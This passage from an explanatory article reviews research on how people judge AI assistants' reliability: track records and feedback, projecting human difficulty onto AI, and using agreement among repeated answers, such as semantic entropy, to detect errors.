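|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI, feedback | Participant very unsure | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: AI, no feedback | Participant very unsure | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: AI, feedback | Participant confident and correct | 67% | – | 21% |
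| 3: AI, no feedback | Participant confident and correct | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4: AI, feedback | Participant confident, half of them correct | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: human, feedback | Participant confident, half of them correct | 51% | 45% | – |

The last questions differed between experiments, so comparisons within an experiment are safer than comparisons across them. The choice of question makes a large difference. In Experiment 1, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded 35% of the students it disagreed with on the fourth question, which they had felt sure about, and 61% on the fifth, which they had felt unsure about.

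### How much should four results have changed?

Suppose a participant starts out thinking that every accuracy from 0 to 100% is equally likely. After four right answers, the assistant's expected accuracy is 5/6, or 83%. After four wrong answers, it is 1/6, or 17%. Participants' own first answers were right only about half the time, so someone who went by the record alone should always have switched in the first case and never in the second. The 95% in Experiment 1 is close to the first prediction, but the 61% is far from the second. Even with immediate feedback, many students kept following an assistant that had been wrong all four times. They may have found its arguments convincing, or had too little confidence in their own answers to keep them.

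Paying attention to the record didn't make the students in Experiment 1 more accurate, though. On the last questions, they were right 51% of the time before the conversation and 47% after it. The researchers had made the assistant right on half of these questions regardless of its record, so the record contained no information about the last answer. In Experiment 3, a good record did harm by leading two thirds of the students to abandon a correct answer.

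That setup is artificial, since real assistants don't usually start arguing for wrong answers on the fifth question. But an ordinary assistant can produce the same result by chance. If it is right 80% of the time on unrelated questions, it will get the fifth wrong one time in five, however well it did on the first four.

The experiments also didn't test how people respond when an assistant gives different answers to the same question, which is the variation that makes an AI assistant unlike a colleague. The researchers chose the mixed assistant's answers, two right and two wrong, and it would nearly always have defended the same ones if a participant had asked again. No one asked the same question twice. The results therefore concern how people learn an assistant's average accuracy, and can't show whether they understand that an assistant may have got an answer right by chance.

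### Why did a good record help AI more than people?

Experiment 4 compared OpenAI's GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants arguing for whichever answer the researchers gave them. All 263 people receiving advice got feedback. Over the whole experiment, they ended up choosing the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65%. But these figures include questions on which the adviser and the participant agreed from the start.

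The last question is more informative because the adviser always disagreed with the participant. When the adviser was an AI, 90% of participants switched to its answer if it had been right four times out of four, and 55% did if it had been right twice. For human advisers with the same records, the figures were 51% and 45%, which is not a significant difference.

Jones and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that people think AI is more deterministic than humans, so they expect its past behavior to continue. If so, they are mistaken, because humans are more deterministic than AI, at least on simple facts that a person either knows or doesn't.

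The other explanation is that the human advisers argued badly. When they argued for the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. One claimed that Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall. Someone who hears such an argument and then learns that the answer was right may reasonably think the adviser was lucky. This fits the questionnaires, in which participants recognized that human advisers with perfect records had made fewer errors but didn't rate them as more reliable.

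The second explanation seems more likely, because the researchers never told participants whether the adviser was human. Nearly everyone who talked to the AI guessed they were talking to an AI, but so did 53% of those who talked to a person. Those who mistook a person for an AI were about as likely to switch as those who correctly thought they were talking to a person. This evidence isn't decisive, and a better test would give everyone the same explanations, tell half of them that the adviser is an AI, and measure whether its record matters more to them.

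### Trust starts high

In Experiment 4, the AI persuaded 83% of the participants who disagreed with it on the first question, before it had any track record. Human advisers persuaded 50%. Jones and colleagues conclude that people's trust in AI mostly starts high and then falls if they see it make mistakes.

This is probably right in general, but a good record does seem to add something, and an assistant can still gain trust from people who start out sure of themselves. The 83% comes from first questions on which the AI was usually arguing for the right answer, whereas it was right on only half of the last questions. A fairer comparison uses first questions on which it was also right half the time, and there its success rate rose from 74% on the first questions to 90% on the last. In Experiment 3, 67% of students gave up a correct answer after feedback had confirmed that the assistant's first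 four answers were right, compared with 38% of those who saw the same record without feedback.

In *A race to belief*, Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025) studied where this initial trust comes from. They asked 102 Colombian students whether they would rather consult a chatbot or a person in each of 30 imaginary situations where someone needed guidance. They used the choices and response times to estimate how each decision developed, with a model in which evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold for one option or the other. In this model, a person can favor chatbots by starting closer to the chatbot's threshold or by building up evidence for the chatbot faster.

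The students started at 0.52 on a scale where 0.5 is neutral. On factual questions, the evidence moved quickly toward the chatbot, at an average rate of −1.26. On personal and social questions, it moved toward the human at a rate of 0.70. So the students seem to have had little general preference for AI, but they developed one when the question was factual.

Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas suggest that such fast decisions may help explain why trust in AI collapses after errors. Their students never saw a chatbot answer anything, so the study offers no evidence for this. The finding that 61% of people followed an assistant after four straight errors suggests that trust doesn't always collapse.

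### How fast do people learn from prompt feedback?

An assistant's record is easiest to learn from in experiments that give people feedback on every answer. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used a simulated AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures, with ten trials of each. After every trial, they saw whether the AI had been right and then estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely it was to be right in future.

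The researchers compared these estimates with a standard formula for learning an unknown success rate. It treats a person's starting belief as if it came from S earlier trials:

new estimate = (S × starting estimate + successes) / (S + successes + failures)

Suppose someone believes the AI is right 70% of the time, and holds that belief as firmly as if they had already seen ten trials. Under the formula, their estimate should fall to 7/11, or 64%, after one failure. Participants' estimates moved in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have, so this person's estimate would fall to about 67%. Participants' beliefs about the AI's accuracy also largely determined whether they used its answers, so slow learning would have affected what they did as well as what they reported.

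In a second analysis of the same data, *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju report that 67% of the estimates didn't change after feedback. Those that did change moved by an average of about 95% of what the formula recommends. The overall average of one half therefore came mainly from combining many estimates that didn't change with fewer that moved by roughly the right amount.

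Someone can learn from a result and still report the same estimate. In the example, a success should raise the estimate only from 70% to 73%, and someone who answers in round tens would report 70 again. A failure should lower it to 64%, which rounds to 60. Rounding alone could therefore make failures seem to have more effect than successes, as they did in the data. But rounding probably isn't the full explanation. Participants whose estimates never moved in 30 trials started about as far from the AI's actual accuracy as everyone else, but they ended a task about 30 percentage points away on average, compared with 21 for the others.

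Even people who followed the formula perfectly would have learned only the AI's average accuracy at a task such as grammar, not which questions it was likely to get wrong.

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 participants watch an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them. To measure reliance, they then had participants bid for chances to use the tool, with a reward of $0.50 whenever it produced the right diagram. Bids averaged $0.27 after one failure, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five, so people did adjust to what they had seen.

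The adjustment looks small, but that need not be a mistake. Someone who took the success rates of 90%, 70% and 50% at face value, and didn't mind risk, would have bid $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25, a gap of 20 cents between highest and lowest instead of the actual 6. Ten diagrams are a small sample, though, and people who gave their earlier beliefs equal weight would have halved that gap. Participants also had to write their own instructions for the tool, so any doubts about their ability to do that would have reduced it further.

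Immediate feedback can mislead people when it comes from a single uncertain event. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 1,511 people in total. Participants predicted whether couples who had met at speed dating would want a second date, first on their own and then after seeing an AI's prediction. Telling participants what each couple had decided affected their trust in the AI more reliably than explaining how the AI made its predictions, but participants' own predictions hardly improved.

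One problem was that participants overreacted when they followed the AI and it turned out to be further from the truth than their own first guess. They trusted it much less on the next couples and often moved their predictions away from its advice. But a good forecast will often look bad. If a couple has a 70% chance of wanting a second date, there is a 30% chance that they won't want one, and the AI's forecast of 70% will then look worse than a person's guess of 40%.

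### Do people give up on algorithms after an error?

Ten years ago, the best-known finding about trust in machines was that people trusted them too little. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described five studies in which people predicted how well business students would do after admission, or how US states would rank by number of airline passengers. A statistical model made the same predictions more accurately. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on a human's predictions or the model's.

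Participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't. The 741 people who saw both the model and a human perform were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83% of them saw it do better. Seeing the human's errors didn't significantly reduce the share who chose the human, although those errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's in predictions about students and nearly twice as large in predictions about airline passengers.

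Jones and colleagues note that later work, by Logg and others in 2019, found situations in which people trust algorithms too much rather than avoid them. But people may still trust them too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public and found that both groups rejected correct advice from an AI more often than they accepted incorrect advice. Each group rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, though some of these people may have been confident in their own answers rather than distrustful of the AI.

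Experiment 4 shows how both findings can be true. Among participants whose adviser had a mixed record, the share who switched to the adviser's answer fell from 74% on the first question to 55% on the last when the adviser was an AI, but only from 50% to 45% when the adviser was human. As in 2015, errors seem to have reduced the machine's influence more than the human's. But the AI started so far ahead that it was still more persuasive afterwards.

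Dietvorst and colleagues also showed participants the true result after every prediction. Most people who use an assistant see far fewer of its errors, so they have less reason to stop trusting it.

### What do people go by without feedback?

People who can't find out whether an assistant was right can still compare its answers with their own. Ahn and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Lu and Yin, which found that people with little feedback judge a model's reliability by how often it agrees with them.

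This works to some extent for people who know the subject. On questions with two options, suppose the user is right with probability u, the assistant is right with probability a, and their errors are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

chance of agreement = ua + (1 − u)(1 − a)

A user who is right 70% of the time will agree with a 90% accurate assistant on 66% of questions and with a 60% accurate one on 54%, so a 30-point difference in accuracy produces only a 12-point difference in agreement. A user who is right half the time will agree with every assistant on half the questions, and so can't learn anything about an assistant's accuracy from how often they agree.

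Participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments were in roughly that position, averaging 49% accuracy in the first two. The researchers also had the assistant agree with each participant on exactly two of the first four questions. Experiment 2 may therefore underestimate how much people can learn about an assistant without feedback when they know the subject well.

Agreement with an assistant misleads users when both make the same error. If the office worker doesn't know about the printed tax table, she may calculate $2,789 from the brackets. She would then mark the assistant right if it answered $2,789 and wrong if it gave the correct answer, $2,792.

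Some earlier studies found that people could judge advisers without feedback. Jones and colleagues describe one from 2000, in which Yaniv and Kleinberger asked people to guess the years of historical events and gave them an adviser's estimates. An adviser who dates the US Constitution to 1450 is clearly unreliable, while one who says 1778 is close enough to seem knowledgeable. When an adviser only chooses between two options, people can't see how far off the adviser is. A chatbot can also give a fluent explanation for a strange answer, whereas an estimate of a year comes without one.

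In another study, from 2021, Pescetelli and Yeung found that people trusted advisers who confidently agreed with them. Trusting such advisers helps only if the answers they agree on are usually right. An assistant's stated confidence may affect users too, but it is useful only if it reflects how likely the answer is to be right.

People who reject an assistant's wrong answer may not trust the assistant any less afterward. In Experiment 3, some students talked with the assistant and got no feedback. When it disagreed with them on early questions, 81% accepted its answer if it was right, compared with 48% if it was wrong, so they could apparently tell some good arguments from bad ones. But on the last question, students whose assistant had always been wrong trusted it as much as those whose assistant had always been right. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students felt sure enough to keep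 their own answers, but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

People also don't always act on their opinions of an assistant. In Experiment 2, students rated the assistant with a perfect record as less often wrong than the other two, yet they followed all three equally. In Experiment 1, participants whose assistant had always been wrong rated its reliability 2.5 out of 7 on average, even though 61% of them had just taken its advice.

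### How an 80% assistant gets a 94% record

Outside an experiment, users usually notice only some of an assistant's errors. Suppose an assistant is right 80% of the time and the user notices 30% of its errors. Out of 100 answers, 80 are right and 20 are wrong. The user notices 6 of the wrong ones and remembers the other 94 answers as right, so the assistant seems to have a 94% success rate. In general:

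remembered success rate = 1 − (share of errors noticed) × (actual error rate)

| Actual accuracy | Notices 10% of errors | Notices 30% | Notices 60% | Notices all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 96% | 88% | 76% | 60% |
| 80% | 98% | 94% | 88% | 80% |
| 90% | 99% | 97% | 94% | 90% |

The 30% figure is invented, but it may be close to reality when users know little about a subject. In Experiment 2, the assistant was as persuasive on the last question when it argued for a wrong answer as when it argued for a right one.

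The track record a user remembers depends on how visible an assistant's errors are as well as how common they are. An assistant that is right 80% of the time seems right 94% of the time if the user notices 30% of its errors, and so does one that is right 90% of the time if the user notices 60%. Wrong code often fails visibly, while errors about history are easy to miss, so someone who uses an assistant for both could easily conclude that it is better at history when it is better at code.

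Unnoticed errors also make changes in accuracy look smaller. If an assistant's accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, a user who notices 30% of its errors will see its apparent success rate fall only from 94% to 88%. Asking more questions doesn't correct the estimate. After 1,000 questions at 80% accuracy, the user would still estimate about 94%, with the usual margin of error under two percentage points.

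The same thing happens with a single question. In the earlier example of an 80% accurate assistant with a repeat correlation of 0.5, the chance of a right answer on the next try was 90% after a success and 40% after a failure. If the user notices only 30% of errors, 94 of every 100 answers seem right, but 14 of those are wrong. The average chance of a right answer after an apparent success is therefore (80 × 0.9 + 14 × 0.4) / 94, or 83%. An apparent success raises the forecast by only 3 percentage points, compared with 10 for a confirmed one.

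A user can avoid this by choosing some answers at random, checking them thoroughly and ignoring the rest. If the user checks 30 of the 100 answers in the example, about 24 will be right, which matches the true rate of 80%. The choice has to be random, because people who check only the answers that look suspicious will still miss the errors that look right.

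## Do people carry their trust over to the right tasks?

Even an accurate record covers only the questions a user has already asked. The office worker may next want the assistant to work out a tax credit, plan a business trip or translate a letter, and she has to guess how far its success with the tax table carries over. She would have to make a similar guess about her colleague, but she has a lifetime of practice with people. Several experiments suggest that users apply what they know about people to AI.

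### Failing an easy task

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) describe how people judge one another using the ability model, in which a person's chance of solving a problem rises with their ability in the subject and falls with the problem's difficulty. Designers of school tests make similar assumptions when they turn a pupil's answers into a score.

Under this model, some results are much more informative than others. Suppose strong pupils solve 98% of easy problems and 70% of hard ones, while weak pupils solve 80% and 20%. A teacher who thinks a new pupil is equally likely to be strong or weak should draw these conclusions from a single answer:

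| Pupil's answer | Probability that the pupil is strong |
|---|---|
| Right on a hard problem | 78% |
| Right on an easy problem | 55% |
| Wrong on a hard problem | 27% |
| Wrong on an easy problem | 9% |

Dreyfuss and Raux propose that people use the same model for AI, and also assume that whatever is hard for people is hard for AI. They call this *human projection* and describe its strength with a number λ (lambda) between 0 and 1:

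perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for AI

Testing the idea required problems whose difficulty for people didn't predict how well an AI would do. The study used 414 multiple-choice questions from international school math tests and measured each one's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% correctly in August 2023, compared with 67% for people. Human difficulty explained only 0.2% of the variation in its results. It got about one in five wrong among easy and hard problems alike, a pattern no human test-taker showed. That model is long obsolete, but the test still shows what people do when human difficulty is useless as a guide.

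People still judged ChatGPT by how hard problems are for humans. A group of 911 people estimated its chance of success at about 90% on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest. Another group's estimates for a randomly chosen person fell from 85% to 30%. The gentler slope for ChatGPT doesn't necessarily mean that people relied less on human difficulty when judging it. The most optimistic tenth of those judging a person gave estimates with almost the same slope, so participants may simply have thought that AI was better at math.

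Participants also revised their estimates after seeing one of ChatGPT's answers. As the ability model predicts, a success raised their estimates more if the problem was hard, and a failure lowered them more if the problem was easy. The problem's difficulty mattered about twice as much after a success as after a failure.

### All or nothing

If ability is a single scale, an AI that beats people at one kind of problem should beat them at every kind. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that someone who projects fully can never settle on using AI for only one of two kinds of task, even when that would be best. They apply whatever they learn about the AI from one kind of task to the other, so they end up using it for both or for neither.

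One experiment tested this with 117 people and two sets of math problems. People solved 78% of the grade-school problems and 23% of the high-school ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. Participants assigned 60 problems one at a time, to a person or to the AI, and saw whether their choice solved the problem. They then decided who would do ten more problems of each type. Giving the grade-school problems to a person and the high-school ones to the AI would produce 14.4 right answers out of 20 on average, compared with 13.2 if the AI did them all.

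For half the participants, the AI was called Morgan, had a human-like logo and seemed to type its answers. The others saw a "black box". With Morgan, 34% of participants gave the AI everything and 55% chose the best division of work. With the black box, 15% gave it everything and 73% chose the best division.

Luck could account for some of the bad choices. A participant who tried the person and the AI 15 times each on grade-school problems would have about a one-in-six chance of seeing the AI do better. But luck doesn't explain why the human-like presentation more than doubled the share who gave the AI everything, although the two groups were small. In an earlier sample of 309 people, presenting the AI as a black box reduced overuse without making the best division more common. Dreyfuss and Raux think those participants had misjudged which problems were hard for people, so they told the later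 participants the problems' grade levels.

### A useless answer about car seats

Dreyfuss and Raux also studied Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey matches each question to an answer in a bank that people have checked, so its usual mistake is to give a good answer to a different question. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, Dewey might explain where in the car to install one, or which baby food is best. Both answers are useless, but a person could more easily make the first mistake.

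In the experiment, 905 parents and expectant parents read three useful answers from Dewey and then two useless ones. The useless answers were understandable mistakes for half the participants and stranger mistakes for the other half. The stranger mistakes lowered estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than the understandable ones did. Participants could then choose a link to Dewey or to a list of parenting articles. Dewey was chosen by 49% of those who saw understandable mistakes and 39% of those who saw stranger ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second used Dewey, but those percentages represent only about 15 and 6 people.

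A strange mistake by a human adviser would suggest confusion or carelessness. A strange match by Dewey is weaker evidence about the rest of its answers, because Dewey measures similarity between texts differently from a human reader. Strange mistakes may also do less harm, even if people lose more trust over them, because users are more likely to catch them. Nobody will mistake advice on baby food for advice on car seats, but a user may well act on an answer that almost fits the question.

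People don't always act on this reaction. In the experiment by Anthis and colleagues on AI-made diagrams, some participants saw the tool fail on the simplest diagrams and others saw it fail on the most complex. Their average bids to use it were $0.23 and $0.25, which is not a significant difference, although failures on simple diagrams lowered people's stated expectations of AI more. The exception was people who rarely read or watched anything about AI, who bid significantly less after seeing five failures on simple diagrams than after seeing five on complex ones.

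Anthis and colleagues suggest that users may care less about whether an AI fails like a person than about whether they can see where it fails. People readily rely on a calculator, though it is nothing like a person, because they know what it can do. A tool that fails on simple diagrams is odd, but users can easily learn when it fails. Reactions also depend on what researchers measure. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants only rated an AI, and they took off about 12 extra points when it missed people a human would easily have seen.

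### How a better model can be worse to use

People also generalize from one subject to another. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) uses the term *human generalization function* for the rule that takes someone from an answer they have seen to a belief about another question. In the survey, people estimated a language model's chance of answering a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different one, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such examples, with questions from 79 tasks in subjects such as law, literature and logic.

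For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimates. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained software to find pairs that would change them, so their collection overstates how often people generalize. Dreyfuss and Raux point out that the ability model can explain why people often don't generalize, if people think that skill in math goes with skill in physics but not in literature.

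Vafa and colleagues illustrate the danger of generalizing too far with an example of two models. One can answer every arithmetic question and nothing else. The other, a better model, can also do multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. A user who tries both correctly concludes that the weaker model can only do arithmetic, but wrongly concludes that the better one can do all math.

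Suppose the user has ten questions of each kind. The user gives the weaker model only the arithmetic questions, and it answers all ten correctly. The user gives the better model all 30, and it answers 20 correctly and ten incorrectly. If each right answer earns one point and each wrong answer loses c points, the weaker model scores 10 and the better one scores 20 − 10c. So the better model is worse to use whenever a wrong answer loses more points than a right answer earns.

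The researchers then used their survey data to predict where people would use real models. Larger models did better when mistakes did little harm. When mistakes did serious harm, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse, because people became overconfident after a short exchange. These were predictions, not observations of people at work, and newer models have fewer gaps, which should reduce the harm. But the arithmetic above still applies to any gap a user doesn't know about, and users have less reason to look for gaps in an impressive model.

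### One intelligence or several?

People seem to expect an AI's abilities at different tasks to be more closely linked than a person's. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, had 203 people answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and math. After each set, participants estimated how many questions another person or an AI had answered correctly. Two thirds of the participants then saw the true score.

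Participants who got no feedback expected the AI to beat their own score by 3.0 questions out of 12 on average, and another person to beat it by 0.8. Participants who got feedback made more accurate estimates but still believed in a single, general intelligence. When a weak AI disappointed them in the first round, they lowered their estimates for all four subjects, including math and video games, where their estimates had already been too low. They learned something about the AI's strengths and weaknesses, but expected its scores in different subjects to be much more closely related than a person's.

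In this experiment, they were wrong, because the AI's abilities were no more closely related than the people's. But the researchers had arranged that by choosing language models separately for each subject, so that the AI's scores would match those of real people. The experiment therefore shows what people expect of AI, but not whether they would be wrong about a real assistant.

The expectation that an assistant good at one task will be good at others is partly right. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated eight kinds of ability for several AI systems. It found that the systems had similar patterns of strengths and weaknesses but differed in overall level, with the two Gemini 3 models scoring highest. Across the systems, language and knowledge of facts and meanings were among the strongest abilities, while planning actions was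 among the weakest. So if one assistant beats another at language, it will probably beat it at planning too, but that doesn't mean it plans as well as it writes.

The experiment by Biswas and colleagues also tested how beliefs about an AI carry over from one task to the next. The simulated AI was right 90% of the time about pictures, 60% on travel plans and 30% on grammar, and participants met these tasks in random order. For every 10 points higher that participants estimated the AI's accuracy at the end of one task, their first estimate for the next was about 3 points higher. Someone who ended the picture task with an estimate of 85% rather than 55% would therefore start a grammar task that came next with an estimate about nine points higher, even though the AI was usually wrong about grammar.

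Biswas and colleagues compare this with a rational user who starts afresh with each task, which seems too strict a standard. Before someone has seen an AI correct any grammar, its record on other tasks is relevant, if weak, evidence. The greater danger is that people are then too slow to revise the estimate they based on that record, as they were in this experiment.

### When one AI fails, do people blame the others?

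Trust can also carry over between systems. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies with 3,724 people in total, mostly about errors in government services. In one, participants read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose weekly care allowance had been wrongly cut from 56 hours to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. They then rated how likely another algorithm or another person was to make such mistakes in Kentucky. The average rating on a seven-point scale was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

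Two more of the studies suggest that the difference in blame arises because people think algorithms resemble one another more than government workers do. The average ratings of resemblance were 5.60 for algorithms and 4.46 for workers, and this belief statistically accounted for the difference in blame. When the researchers explained that different contractors had built the algorithms, which had little in common, the ratings for algorithms and people were no longer significantly different. Knowing more about AI made no difference. The students in the Princeton and Rutgers experiment also generalized more from one member of a group they thought was uniform.

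Longoni and colleagues tested whether the difference arose because people expect algorithms to make more errors, whatever they have just read. In some studies, they told participants that 35% to 40% of such benefit calculations were wrong in general, and the difference remained.

Blaming one state's algorithm for another's error makes little sense if the two have nothing in common. AI assistants have more in common, as their similar profiles suggest, and the same questions tend to be hard for many of them. If one assistant gets the printed tax table wrong, the office worker has good reason to doubt another assistant's answer to the same question, but much less reason to stop using that other assistant for translation.

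### Do current models fail where people fail?

Projection is a sensible shortcut to the extent that tasks that are hard for people are also hard for AI. Research from 2025 and 2026 mostly finds a partial match. *HUME* (2025) compared people and models on 19 combinations of task and language. The average rank correlation was 0.52, and GPT-5's was 0.47, where 1 would mean that the tasks had the same order of difficulty for both and 0 would mean no relationship. If you picked two tasks at random, the one that was easier for people would also be easier for the model about two times in three, by the formula for bell-curve scores given earlier.

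The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that models succeed less often at software tasks that take human experts longer. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) compared how difficult seven kinds of confusing sentence were for people and for models. The order of difficulty for larger models was closer to the human order, and OpenAI's o4-mini reached a correlation of 0.93. This is weak evidence about anything else because the comparison covered only seven kinds of sentence.

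How hard a task is for people can still badly mislead users about what the best models can do. *The Shared Word* (2026) tested models on Dutch word puzzles and collected three human judgments on each. A mid-sized model, Aya Expanse 32B, solved 18% of the puzzles where all three human judgments were wrong and 47% of those where all three were right. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the puzzles where all three were wrong. A user who expected it to fail on those puzzles too would have rejected many correct answers.

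*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) combined the results of many studies in which AI graded pupils' short answers. It found that how well human graders agreed with one another did not reliably predict how well the AI agreed with them. Human graders may disagree because the marking rules are vague, whereas a child's unusual spelling can cause a model to misgrade an answer.

Models have also failed at tasks people find trivial. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), from Google DeepMind and others, includes famous puzzles rewritten to have easy answers, and the leading reasoning models of the time still got some wrong. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes research on "potemkin understanding", in which a model passes one test of a concept but fails another that would be easy for anyone who understood it. For example, it might define metaphor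 correctly but fail to recognize one.

*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) concludes that people's intuitions about how AI performance carries over from task to task are "dramatically off the mark". That is too strong for averages, given correlations of about 0.5, but closer to the truth for a single question, where how hard people find it leaves most of the variation unexplained. Asking a model which questions people find hard may not help either. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), models' difficulty estimates tended to match one another but not the students' actual results.

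### Uneven is not the same as erratic

Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, describes AI performance as having pockets of competence and holes of error whose locations users don't know at first. These holes are a different problem from chance variation on a single question, because an assistant can be better at some topics than others without getting the same question right on one try and wrong on the next.

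Suppose two assistants are each right 80% of the time. One is always right on four topics out of five and always wrong on the fifth, while the other has an 80% chance of being right on any question. A user who asks the first assistant only about its four good topics will see no errors, however many questions they ask, but every answer on the fifth will be wrong. Checking a single answer on that topic would reveal the problem.

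The erratic assistant's record is a fair guide to its average accuracy on any topic, but the user can't tell from it which fifth of the answers are wrong, even after sorting the record by topic. The user needs evidence about each answer to avoid the erratic assistant's errors, whereas avoiding the uneven assistant's errors requires testing more topics.

Real assistants are both uneven and erratic, and the earlier formulas can be extended to cover this. Let τ (tau) be the share of the variation in right and wrong answers that lies between topics. It can't be larger than ρ, which also includes differences between questions on the same topic. The chance of a right answer to a different question on the same topic is p + τ(1 − p) after one success and p(1 − τ) after one failure. With 80% average accuracy, ρ = 0.5 and τ = 0.1, the forecasts are:

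| Next question | After one success | After one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Same question in a new chat | 90% | 40% |
| Different question on the same topic | 82% | 72% |
| Question on an unrelated topic | 80% | 80% |

The value of τ is invented, but it is realistic for some work. It would be about 0.11 for a user who gave Claude Opus 5 equal numbers of the earlier retail and travel tasks, on which it succeeded 81% and 50% of the time. So one success should hardly change what the user expects from other questions on the same topic. For the colleague, τ is probably much higher, because someone who knows one tax rule often knows the others.

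Checking many answers on one topic does show how accurate the assistant is there on average, and sometimes shows a useful pattern in its errors. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested models on benefits and insurance rules, whose main difficulty was exceptions nested inside other exceptions. In the March 2026 tests, the models sometimes turned down people who qualified, but never approved anyone who didn't. Someone who knew this could have accepted every approval and checked only the refusals.

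A user's knowledge of where an assistant is weak can go out of date quickly. When the tests were repeated six weeks later with the same prompt and software, several of the accuracy figures had changed. Users should therefore test the assistant again after an update.

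## What does it show when repeated answers, or several assistants, agree?

The office worker can't tell from a track record, even a long one on a single topic, whether the answer in front of her is right. She needs a *per-query signal*, which is information that comes with one answer and indicates how likely it is to be right. Agreement is an easy signal to get, because she can ask the same question in several new chats and compare the figures without knowing the correct one. If the figures differ, that is a sign that something is wrong. If they match, she knows that the model answers consistently, but the figure could still be wrong.

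### Counting answers by meaning

The simplest way to use agreement is majority voting, which researchers call *self-consistency*. A program draws several answers to the same question and returns the most common one. This works when the wrong answers differ from one another. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. A single try will probably be wrong, but a vote over many tries will nearly always be right. If the wrong answers are all the same, voting backfires, as in the earlier example of software that always returned the most common answer.

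Voting is easy when the answers are numbers or letters, but two sentences can mean the same thing in different words. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with this in three steps:

1. Draw several answers to the question. They used ten, at temperature 1.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, given the question. "Paris" and "It's Paris" therefore count as one answer to a question about the capital of France. A language model makes these comparisons.
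3. Compute the entropy of the groups, a standard measure of how spread out they are.

If pⱼ is the share of the answers that fall into group j, then:

semantic entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

For ten answers that split 9–1, the entropy is −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.095 + 0.230, or about 0.33. For a 4–3–3 split, it is 0.367 + 0.361 + 0.361, or about 1.09. Raising *e* to the entropy gives a more intuitive number, the count of equally common answers that would be just as spread out.

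| How ten answers split | Semantic entropy | Equivalent number of equally common answers |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 0 | 1 |
| 9–1 | 0.33 | 1.4 |
| 5–5 | 0.69 | 2 |
| 4–3–3 | 1.09 | 3.0 |
| 5–1–1–1–1–1 | 1.50 | 4.5 |
| All different | 2.30 | 10 |

Entropy measures how widely the answers are spread, while a vote picks the most common one. Ten answers split 5–5 have lower entropy than ten split 5–1–1–1–1–1, but only the second split produces a clear winner in a vote. Farquhar and colleagues also have a version of the entropy measure that uses token probabilities as well as counts, and it performs about equally well.

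Ten matching answers don't prove that the model always answers that way. By the same calculation as for a clean record, it could still give a different answer up to 26% of the time. The grouping can go wrong too. Farquhar and colleagues asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and some answers gave the full date while others gave only the year. The method put them in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable. Long texts need extra work because they contain many claims. For biographies by GPT-4, the researchers split each text into single claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and compared new answers to those questions with the original claim.

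### How well does agreement predict a right answer?

A common measure of such signals is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for an entropy measure that ignored meaning.

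Results since then have been mixed. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026), semantic entropy was the best single method on trivia and biomedical questions, but its AUROC was only 0.70 on a harder set of medical questions. *BEACON* (2026) reports an AUROC of just 0.60 for semantic entropy on its own benchmark, compared with 0.82 for the best run of a detector that combines 31 measures. The paper promotes that detector, so its comparison deserves some caution.

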